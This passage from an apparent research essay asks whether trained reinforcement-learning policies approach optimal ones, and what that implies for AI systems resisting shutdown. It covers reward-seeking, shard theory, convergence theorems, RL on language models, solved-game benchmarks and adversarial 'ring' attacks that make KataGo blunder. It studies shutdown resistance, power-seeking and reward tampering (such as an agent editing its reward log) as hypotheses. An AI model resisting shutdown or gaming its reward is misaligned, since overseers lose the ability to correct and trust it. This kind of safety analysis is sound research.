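The difficulty fades as power approaches its maximum. Tarsney calls power absolute if the agent can bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can rule out the disaster and secure the outcome it wants, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utilities change smoothly with the options available. Most such agents would be tempted by it unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a lot to seek it. This is why Tarsney makes an exception for such agents in his otherwise mixed verdict.

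This suggests that rising capability may close the gap by raising $D$ as well as by lowering $E$. In the example of the rare shutdown choice, a regret of 1 gave no limit on acceptance with 50 points at stake, but would limit it to 20% with 5,000 points at stake.

Strictly speaking, $D$ compares an action with optimal behaviour, so it depends on the environment and the reward, not on the agent's skill. It rises when developers give a system more to work with, such as wider permissions or control of more equipment. Greater skill increases the amount that the agent itself would lose. In the five-endings example, the right-hand branch was worth 1/2 to the agent that knew only one of that branch's endings and 3/4 to the agent that knew all three.

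The other qualification is that the regret $E$ may grow along with the stakes $D$. Suppose the optimal return rises from 100 to 10,000 and the trained policy still earns 99% of it, so its regret is now 100. With 5,000 points at stake, the ratio of regret to stakes is still 0.02, and a choice that arises once in 1,000 episodes is as unconstrained as before. Higher stakes tighten the bound only if the return lost to the agent's mistakes elsewhere grows more slowly than the stakes.

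Tarsney also describes a future in which AI agents live among many others of comparable strength, as people do now, and none can hope for anything like absolute power. Trying to get it would be risky and would mean giving up other things worth having. Resisting shutdown could then be the worse action for some goals, and for those goals a policy with lower regret would resist less often.

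## How reward shapes a policy during training

The regret bound holds for any policy, whatever process produced it. Predicting the behavior that the bound doesn't determine requires looking at that process. For neural networks, the standard process is the policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when they turn out better than usual. Both positions on trained systems accept this description of training but disagree about what kind of policy results.

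### One update, step by step

In the simplest version, the policy keeps one adjustable number $\theta(s,a)$ for each action in each state. A formula known as the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta(s,a')}}.$$

The higher an action's score, the more likely the policy is to choose it, though every action's probability stays above zero. A large network computes the same kind of scores from parameters shared across all states.

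Training repeats a short cycle. The agent samples an action from its current probabilities and carries on until it has collected a return $G$. The training procedure subtracts a baseline $b$, which is an estimate of the return this policy usually gets from that state, and then changes the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the probability of the action just taken. The update moves them in that direction if the return was above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it was below. The step size $\eta$ scales the move.

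For example, suppose an agent has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and is trained with a step size of 1. At first it picks the better action 1% of the time, so its average reward is 0.901, which is used as the baseline. When it picks the better action, the reward is 0.099 above the baseline, and the update raises that action's probability to about 1.2%. When it picks the worse one, the reward is only 0.001 below the baseline, and the probabilities barely change.

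Reward appears in the formula only inside the multiplier $G-b$. The direction of the change comes from the action the agent took and the parameters it already had. Suppose the agent has only ever taken the worse action. Its running average is then 0.9, so the multiplier is zero each time it repeats that action. The update would be the same whether the untried action gave a reward of 1 or a million. Each update therefore depends only on rewards the agent has collected, whereas an optimal policy depends on the rewards for all the available actions.

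Averaging the update over everything the agent might do gives the exact gradient. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write it in a form that amounts to

$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi}}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = m(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a),$$

where $m(s)$ counts visits to the state as it did in the regret bound, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour there. The terms in the regret sum were $m(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,D(s,a)$, which is nearly the same product. A mistake in a rarely visited state therefore adds little to regret and also receives little correction. Consider a policy that accepts shutdown half the time when accepting costs 50 points, so that accepting is 25 points worse than its average. If the choice arises in every episode, the gradient for accepting is $1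 \times 0.5 \times (-25)$, or $-12.5$. If it arises in one episode in 1,000, the gradient is $-0.0125$. Direct training pressure is weakest in the same situations that the regret bound fails to constrain.

In a network with shared parameters, training on common situations also changes behaviour in rare ones, but the reward available in those rare situations has almost no effect on the direction of the change.

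### Turner's argument, premise by premise

*Reward is not the optimization target* builds on this feature of the update. Turner first defines the idea he is arguing against. A "reward optimizer" is an agent that earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A person like this would give up the pizza to get the pleasure of eating it. An agent can earn high reward throughout training without ever facing such a choice, so we can't tell from its score whether it is a reward optimizer.

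He starts from the premise that reward's only effect is to change the computations inside the agent. This premise is hard to fault as a reading of the formula. He suggests the term "cognition-updater" instead, because "reward" sounds like something the agent must want.

Turner then claims that the computations training strengthens early on are about the world, such as the rubbish-collecting robot's ways of detecting and grasping rubbish. Reward could also strengthen thoughts about reward if the robot had any, but Turner asks why anyone would expect it to have them. If the training room is blue, the robot might equally well throw rubbish away because it thinks this will make the walls blue, and nobody worries about that.

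In the argument's last step, a more intelligent robot learns that a certain button delivers the update. It considers pressing the button and judges the plan by its existing values. It has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing would strengthen its tendency to press and it would end up collecting less rubbish.

The claim about early computations is the most open to doubt, because it is a guess about what a network contains when reinforcement learning begins. It is plausible for a network that starts from random parameters. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins, so it already contains computations about reward that could be strengthened. Turner's 2022 essay did not analyse this case, and he has since acknowledged that reinforcement learning on language models may well reinforce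 such computations. In 2023 he also limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which excludes agents that use a model of their environment to compute reward-maximising plans.

In the button step, the robot protects its present values because changed values would not get the rubbish collected. Turner writes that the same reasoning follows for most learned goals "by instrumental convergence". In a footnote, his collaborator Quintin Pope adds that the AI would probably want control of the button, to keep others from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. Citing the essay as a general argument against expecting power-seeking is therefore a misreading. The essay argues against predicting a capable agent's behaviour from its training reward, but it relies on learned goals leading to instrumental behaviour.

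*When is reward ever the optimization target* gives a case in which the first of these links fails. A small network learns by policy gradient that the left arm of a two-armed slot machine pays 1 and the right arm pays nothing. If someone swaps the payouts after training stops, the network keeps choosing left. In the Pac-Man table, moving a utility from one ending to another changed the optimal policy immediately, whereas the trained network changes only if training resumes and it still sometimes tries the right arm.

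### Shard theory

Shard theory is Pope and Turner's account of what training installs if it doesn't install the reward as a goal. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner then worked, presents it as a theory of how people acquire values. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over many such events a "shard" forms, an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like the ones that shaped it. LessWrong's *shard theory* page extends the definition to artificial networks, where a shard is a computation that steers behaviour when a context activates it, and that becomes more likely to activate again when it leads to reinforcement.

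Several shards may be active at once. Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans, so that a shard formed by drinking juice favours plans that end in juice. An optimal policy, by contrast, ranks every course of action by the same standard in every situation.

Under shard theory, a robot's response to a shutdown switch depends on which shards the situation activates. A robot that has never encountered a shutdown switch may have no shard that responds to one. But if its rubbish-collecting shard influences planning, and the robot understands that shutdown ends the collecting, that shard favours plans in which the robot stays on. Context-dependent values therefore make the theorems' prediction less certain but do not reverse it.

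Shard theory's main weakness is vagueness. It doesn't specify how large a shard is or how to find one in a network, and almost any behaviour can be described as a mixture of context-dependent influences if one chooses the contexts after seeing the behaviour. A fair test needs measurable contexts and a rival single-goal description that could have fit the behaviour better.

### A network that solves mazes

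A study that Turner supervised comes close to such a test. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. Training lasted 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so the reward barely distinguished between going to the cheese and going to the top right.

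Mini and colleagues then put the cheese elsewhere and tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square. An agent whose only goal was the cheese would always turn towards it. This network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes and otherwise mostly headed for the corner. A simple statistical model using three measurements of distance had 82.4% accuracy in predicting the network's choice, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese.

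Eleven percentage points is a moderate gain. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so the network seems to be drawn to nearby cheese regardless of walls. This suggests a habit rather than planning from one fixed set of preferences. A planner might also go for cheese only when it is near, but it would measure nearness in steps, because that is how far it has to travel in a maze.

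The researchers also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of internal values that roughly map the maze) about halfway through the network showed where the cheese was. Replacing the values in these channels with values from a maze whose cheese was elsewhere changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacements came from a maze with cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11%. Setting one of the 32,768 values to a high number was often enough to send the network to a spot the researchers chose, although it sometimes ignored this false cheese, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

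The study partly supports each position. The network contains a representation of a goal's location that drives its behaviour, so "learned goal" is more than a metaphor here. Whether the network pursues that goal depends on the context, as shard theory predicted. But the network is small and has one narrow skill, so the study can't show whether a more capable system would merge such context-dependent habits into a single goal.

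### What the convergence theorems promise

Turner argues that the convergence theorems don't apply "even a little—even in spirit". A defender of the gap-closing claim could accept the evidence above and still cite those theorems to argue that the maze network needed more training or more variety. But by that reasoning, Turner says, a learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict. If drugs on the far side of the world carry a huge reward, value iteration passes that reward back through the table, state by state, until the optimal plan is to go and get them. Real agents don't try everything, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

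That is too strong, and the two-action example shows why. Let $p$ be the probability of the better action. The average reward is $0.9 + 0.1p$, so the better action beats it by $0.1(1-p)$ and the worse one falls short by $0.1p$. With exact gradients, each step widens the difference between the two actions' parameters by $0.2\,p(1-p)$, and the probability itself rises by about

$$\Delta p \approx 0.2\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

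The factor of $p^2$ slows learning. One $p$ arises because the agent seldom takes the action, and the other because the softmax responds weakly to its parameters when a probability is close to zero. An agent that starts at $p_0$ needs roughly $5/p_0$ steps to reach a probability of 1/2. Starting from 0.01, the fuller calculation gives about 540 steps, and $p$ is still only about 0.02 halfway through. Starting from one in a million, the agent needs about 5 million steps.

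Training therefore moves the policy toward the optimum, at a speed that depends almost entirely on how often the policy already does the right thing. A better action will become the policy's usual choice fairly soon if the agent already takes it now and then. If the agent almost never takes it, this may not happen within any feasible training run, even though the theorem guarantees that it would eventually.

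Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that softmax policies with a separate parameter for every state and action eventually converge to an optimal policy. Mei and colleagues showed that regret shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, though the constant in that rate can be very large. In one of their examples, three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts out taking the third 94% of the time. If it starts with a 5% probability of taking the best action and 1% of taking the second best, it is close to optimal within 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, it first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

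Long tasks can make the delay far worse. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of states, with at most three actions in each, where learning at one state has to wait for learning at others. The time a state needs is at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed two states earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the state two places after that takes over 5 million. The policy starts with equal probabilities for the actions in each state, and training starts evenly from all states, so neither a bad initial policy nor poor coverage of the states explains the result. The chain was designed as a worst case, so the result doesn't imply that ordinary tasks behave this way.

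The natural policy gradient avoids much of this trouble by rescaling each step to allow for the softmax, which in effect removes the factor $\pi(a \mid s)$ from the update. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues note that PPO, a popular method that was also used to train the maze network, builds on the natural policy gradient. In the two-action example, with the same step size, the natural policy gradient increases the difference between the parameters by 0.1 at every step.

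| Starting probability of the better action | Steps to reach 1/2, ordinary gradient | Steps to reach 1/2, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 540 | About 46 |
| 1 in a million | About 5 million | About 138 |

Here a better training procedure brings the policy closer to the optimal one, but the figures in the table use the exact value of each action. A procedure that learns from samples has to wait until the agent takes the better action, which happens once in a million tries from the lower start. The natural gradient makes better use of the actions the agent has tried, but it doesn't help the agent discover others.

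The convergence proofs also require training to start from every state at least occasionally. Mei and colleagues showed that if training never starts from some states, a policy can converge to behaviour that is suboptimal in those states and optimal in all others. The question of shutdown depends almost entirely on this requirement, which ordinary training may not meet.

The guarantee weakens again when the policy is a network rather than a table, because a network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. For such restricted policies, Agarwal and colleagues bound the shortfall by several terms, only one of which shrinks as training continues. One of the remaining terms is the network's approximation error multiplied by the mismatch factor, which compares where an optimal policy would go with where training goes. A larger network might reduce the approximation error, and broader training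 might reduce the mismatch, so rising capability could still bring policies closer to optimal, though no theorem establishes by how much.

The usual remedy for slow learning is entropy regularisation, a bonus for unpredictability that stops action probabilities from collapsing towards zero. Mei and colleagues proved that it greatly speeds up convergence, but to a policy that balances reward against the bonus rather than one that maximises reward alone. With a bonus weight of 0.1 in the two-action example, the agent ends up choosing the better action only 73% of the time.

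### Selection by training and by researchers

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human preferences, objected to Turner's conclusion in the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than a policy of trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore come to favour the reward-seeking policy. The two policies behave differently when the most rewarded action is not the one that best completes the task, for example when a human grader can be fooled.

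Steven Byrnes defended Turner's side, arguing that no real agent explores everything. Christiano answered that incomplete exploration would plausibly lead an agent to want task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Byrnes replied with a case in which the two are only strongly correlated in the first few examples. The agent could then come to want task completion, reward or both. If it comes to want mainly task completion, and is by then intelligent enough to understand its situation, it may avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible if reward always deviates slightly from task completion, because reasoning about what the grader will like would then nearly always earn slightly more reward.

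If the "actions" in the two-action example stand for ways of deciding, the example suggests that the disagreement between Christiano and Byrnes depends on how much better one way is and how likely the policy is to use it at the start. The time to switch is inversely proportional to both. From a starting probability of 1%, switching takes about 54,000 steps when the rewards are 1 and 0.999, compared with 540 when the gap is 0.1. Christiano's argument is strongest for systems that already reason about graders and often meet flawed ones, while Byrnes's is strongest where the reward is accurate and the idea of pursuing it has rarely come up.

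Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* explains which motivations bring about their own survival in training. An agent might want a high number in the log file where developers record its reward. If it edits the file without changing the reward used for training, training doesn't strengthen that motivation. If passing the tests is its best way to get a high number, it passes them, and training strengthens the motivation as much as it would an honest wish to pass. Which motivations survive therefore depends on what the agent can do. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives an argument from simplicity that favours reward-seeking and similar motives over hidden long-term goals, though it calls the outcome "far from certain". The argument is that a hidden goal needs extra reasoning, which training might gradually remove. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*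 (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure reward-seeking in actual models, which is the right way to settle a question that the update rule doesn't answer.

Selection also happens outside the network. Researchers try many algorithms, network designs and training environments, and keep the ones that score well. Reward shapes this process even if no network represents it, because the researchers care about the score. They can also make changes that gradient updates can't. Showing an agent demonstrations, or starting it on easier versions of a task, might raise the chance of the right action from one in a million to one in a hundred, which would cut the number of steps in the two-action example from 5 million to 540. This work by researchers is a better argument for the gap-closing claim than any convergence theorem, because it explains why regret on popular tasks keeps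 falling even though no proof guarantees that it will.

Selecting models by score brings them closer to the optimum only on the tasks that researchers score, which are mostly tasks with cheap and repeatable tests. Researchers are equally likely to keep two models with equal scores, even if one would resist shutdown in a situation that no test includes. Turner makes the same point about training. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. When developers do test how models respond to shutdown, they presumably discard those that resist. Selection then favours the response developers want, regardless of what most reward functions would favour.

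### What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Language models can already produce many kinds of answers when reinforcement learning begins, because they have learned to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers commonly then train them on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems, and reward correct answers. If the policy gradient can only reweight what a model already does, this training should make good answers more frequent without producing new kinds.

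Researchers test this with a measure called pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models did better than their base models when each got one try, but that the base models matched or overtook them when given many tries. The paper concluded that current training brings out no fundamentally new reasoning patterns and that trained models remain within the limits of their base models.

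*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level word problems that a small model got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer, but answered correctly after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model already solved them in 23.5% of single sampled attempts, on average, and given 64 attempts at each, it solved all 29. The policy gradient can easily raise a probability that large. In the two-action example, going from 23.5% to 50% takes about 27 steps.

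Reward training changes the smallest models very little. *rSIM* (2025) counted reasoning strategies such as self-reflection in models of different sizes. Two models with half a billion parameters showed none before training and improved only slightly, while models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters showed some and learned to use them more. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a formal version of this limit, Davis and Recht's proof that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model can't produce any correct answers. The review also describes a finding that learning from a stronger model's answers does widen the range of problems a model can solve, which fits the idea that reward training stalls when a model produces nothing new to reinforce.

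Other experiments, however, suggest that training can give a model new abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used artificial families of problems designed to require strategies the model didn't have, and training in stages brought the model to a 100% pass rate on one family. It also cites work in which longer training enabled a model to solve more letter puzzles of a kind the base model did badly on. In the study of the 29 word problems, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41% under lenient marking, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes part of this gain as a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, found that about two-thirds of the mathematics and coding studies it covered mainly emphasised better single attempts, while about a third also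 reported gains over many attempts. New abilities appeared most reliably when the reward was accurate, when a checker could grade partial progress, and when the base model was neither hopeless nor already excellent.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A softmax gives every possible answer some probability, so a "new" answer can only be one that was previously too rare to turn up. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each right once in 100 attempts. It will produce the whole solution once in ten billion attempts, so a reward for the final answer alone will practically never reinforce it. If a checker rewards each step, every step starts with a one in 100 chance of success, and the model can learn a solution that it would practically never have produced before. Reward still only reweights behaviour, but repeated reweighting can change a policy a great deal. *What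 RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes how much it usually does so as still in dispute, and mentions a finding that opening an answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain without any training.

For the gap-closing claim, this evidence suggests that reinforcement learning brings language models close to optimal first on tasks that have reliable checkers and that the models already solve reasonably often at the start. The experiments mostly use small models and short problems, so the largest systems may get close to optimal on a wider range of tasks. Training could also strengthen power-seeking even if the sharpening view is correct. People have written many stories in which machines resist being switched off, so a base model probably gives such behaviour some small probability already. If resisting ever earned more reward in a situation that training visited often,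 the policy gradient would only need to make an existing behaviour more likely.

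## How far trained game players are from perfect play

Regret is usually hard to measure. In a few games, though, computers have worked out the best moves in every position, so researchers can compare a trained player with an optimal policy and count its mistakes.

### Solved games and tablebases

Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four are solved games, meaning we know the result when both sides play perfectly. Tic-tac-toe is a draw. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a seven-column grid and try to line up four of their own, is a win for whoever goes first.

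Nobody has solved chess as a whole, but computers have solved every endgame with seven or fewer pieces on the board. Endgame tablebases store the solutions, recording for each position whether the side to move wins, draws or loses against best play, and which moves preserve that result. As *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains, an ordinary chess program finds strong moves in any position but usually can't guarantee that they are optimal, whereas a program with a tablebase can play the positions it covers perfectly by looking up the answer.

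A player who always follows the tablebase therefore has an optimal policy. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a defeat −1, a move that turns a won position into a drawn one has a loss $D$ of 1, and a move that turns it into a lost one has a loss of 2.

Tablebase optimality assumes a perfect opponent. Against a weak opponent, a risky trap might score better than the tablebase move. The opponent's replies help determine the next state, so each opponent gives the player a different environment with its own optimal policy.

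### Leela Chess Zero in the endgame

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that volunteers built to reproduce AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Leela's neural network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The full program also searches by trying out sequences of moves and using the network to judge the resulting positions.

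Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. They used every position in which the side to move could throw away a win or a draw, about 20.7 million positions. A move counted as a mistake only if it worsened the result under perfect play, so a slow win was as good as a fast one. They tested a weak network, which had received 60 updates from a random start, and a strong one, the best in the same series up to May 2021. Search used 400 simulations per move.

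| Player | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network alone | 2,062,448 | 10% |
| Weak network with search | 171,949 | 0.8% |
| Strong network alone | 47,586 | 0.2% |
| Strong network with search | 714 | 0.003% |

Training cut the mistakes the network made without search by a factor of 43. Adding search cut the weak network's mistakes by a factor of 12 and the strong network's by a factor of 67, so search helped more when the network guiding it was better. With both training and search, Leela made about one mistake in 29,000 positions. The test was harder than a match in one respect, because it gave every position equal weight, including many that good players would seldom reach, but these endings are simple by the standards of chess.

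Haque and colleagues grouped positions by how far away checkmate was, and found that the network on its own made more mistakes at distances with fewer positions. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws. The strong network got about 2% of those wrong, compared with about 0.25% of all positions in that ending. They didn't count how often each kind of position came up in training, so this is only indirect evidence that rarity causes mistakes.

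Search occasionally replaced a correct move with a worse one. In one position, the network ranked the winning move first, but search switched to a move that only drew and settled on the winning move again after about 2,700 simulations. In another, the network's choice was wrong, and so was the search's until about 12,000 simulations.

Much longer searches can still fail on composed puzzles. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate, and 92.5% of those positions followed from a single first move. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes another forced checkmate that Leela missed after more than a million positions, although an older style of search would typically find it almost instantly. We can't tell from two puzzles how common such failures are, but they show that extra search helps little while the network directs most of it to the wrong moves.

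### How much computing power perfect play takes

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied how the compute needed for perfect play grows with the size of a game. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, the largest size on which a program called MoHex can play perfectly. Jones then measured how far each agent was from perfect play using Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another.

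Once agents on a given board began to improve, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best rating by about 500 points, until the rating levelled off at perfect play. At that rate, an agent trained with twice as much compute as its opponent wins about two-thirds of their games. Agents could also make up for less training by searching more during play. On the 9×9 board, the best agents matched MoHex, and the quickest of them to train took just under three hours on one graphics card.

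Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If this trend continued, an 11×11 board would need about 49 times as much compute as a 9×9 board, and a 19×19 board would need about 280 million times as much. Jones's data don't cover boards that large, but the example shows that perfect play can take little compute on a small board and still be infeasible on a larger one.

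Jones's results are strong evidence that more training brings return closer to the optimum. They are weaker evidence about behaviour in positions the matches never reached, because Jones measured the outcomes of whole matches.

An agent can also get optimal results with a flawed network. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), AlphaZero agents got optimal results at tic-tac-toe when they used search, but did considerably worse when they chose moves from the network alone. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) checked such agents in every legal tic-tac-toe position and found many where the network picked the winning move but predicted a loss.

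### Common positions and rare ones

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) examines more closely where errors occur. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents of different sizes on several games and counted how often each position came up. In Connect Four, the hundredth most common position came up very roughly a hundredth as often as the most common one, and the great majority of positions hardly ever came up.

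They then compared the agents' predictions of who would win with a solver's exact answers. Larger agents were more accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as positions became rarer. This was surprising because the rarer positions were easier. They mostly come later in the game, with less left to play, and the solver needed far less time for them. AlphaZero doesn't use the policy gradient, but positions that come up more often still have more influence on its training.

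An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), tested Connect Four agents in positions reached by random moves. Agreement with a perfect solver in those positions was a poor predictor of an agent's strength.

Making the network larger doesn't always improve play. In checkers and the board game Oware, Neumann and Gros found that agents improved with size up to a point and then got worse. The best of these Oware agents still weren't playing perfectly, since agents trained with different settings became stronger. Players remove pieces during both games, so many games end in the same few simple positions. The largest Oware networks became more accurate in these endings but less accurate in the openings, which matter more. Neumann and Gros suggest that the networks forgot what they had learned about openings, but haven't established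 exactly why.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), Kong, Ram and Yu checked AlphaZero-style agents move by move. Their Connect Four agents agreed with a perfect solver on 78.5% of moves in 60 games against themselves, and in 58.9% of 56 positions reached by random moves. Every game contained a mistake, usually within the first few moves. These figures probably understate what the method can do, because Neumann and Gros report that their largest Connect Four networks come close to optimal play. The solver also ranks fast wins above slow ones, so some disagreements may not have changed who would win.

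Kong and colleagues also studied Chomp. Players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. On a 10×11 board, ordinary agents played a correct move only 47.4% of the time when one was available. When the researchers added the solver's answers to training, the agents made no mistakes in 60 full games but went wrong in 6 of 35 positions that came from random moves. The sample is small, but the results fit the regret bound, which allows mistakes in positions that the agents' own games don't reach.

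Self-play may cause part of this gap. In Connect Four, players won 14% of the time from positions that the solver scored as lost, because their opponents also made mistakes. Training then reinforces moves that a perfect opponent would have punished.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

No computer can work out perfect play in Go, so researchers can't count a program's mistakes as they can in chess endgames. They can still look for an opponent that makes the program blunder. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its play in any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

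The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the patched version of KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched network playing without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a level they estimate is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the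 ring. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary. A Go expert on the team learned this strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

More search reduced the problem but did not remove it. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it used 10 million search steps per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

Losing a won game is about as large a mistake as a Go player can make. Under the regret bound, a strong player can make such a mistake often only in situations it rarely meets. KataGo had trained against itself and presumably seldom met an opponent trying to surround a ring of this kind. So it could be close to optimal against opponents like itself and still lose almost every game to this opponent.

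### Attempts at defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. This stopped the original adversary almost completely. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, which by then used a wider range of ring positions in a few tenths of a percent of training games. For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that each learned to beat the other's latest version. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network.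 They then trained new adversaries against each program. All of the attacks in this table use some form of ring.

| Go program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

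To a human player, the rings differ only slightly and are equally easy to handle. The networks learned to stop the versions they had seen but could not reliably stop new ones. A different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, won 91% of games against a December 2023 version with 512 search steps.

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding it, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Since changing the type of network didn't help, they suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program never faces an opponent with different strengths and blind spots.

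Ordinary opponents almost never find these weaknesses, and finding them took a great deal of computing, which is fair evidence for the claim that training closes the gap. For most purposes, KataGo's play is a very strong approximation to optimal play. But a shutdown choice that training didn't cover could resemble the ring positions, with high stakes and little practice. This departure from optimal play wouldn't make the policy safe, because a policy that behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar situations could resist shutdown even where the training reward favours accepting it.

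### Language models on solved games

Rada and Lisý (2026) made similar measurements of nine language models in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, by having them play games with known solutions. Six cheaper models chose an optimal move 88% to 99.5% of the time at tic-tac-toe, and 95.5% to 100% of the time at Nim, a game of taking objects from piles. The three strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, were nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe and perfect at Nim.

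In Connect Four, by contrast, the three strongest models beat a random opponent in every game but each lost all ten games against a good but imperfect search program. They lasted about ten moves on average, while perfect play by both sides takes at least 20 moves each. Ten games per model is a small sample, and developers have since released stronger models. Still, the pattern resembles Jones's finding in Hex, in that near-perfect play in a small game doesn't guarantee it in a larger one.

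Rada and Lisý also disguised tic-tac-toe to test whether the cheaper models had merely memorised it. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers, and the first to hold three that add up to a given total wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged on the board so that every winning line adds up to that total. In the harder of two such versions, two of the six models did markedly worse than in ordinary tic-tac-toe, and the other four did at least as well. Much of this skill therefore doesn't depend on the game's familiar form.

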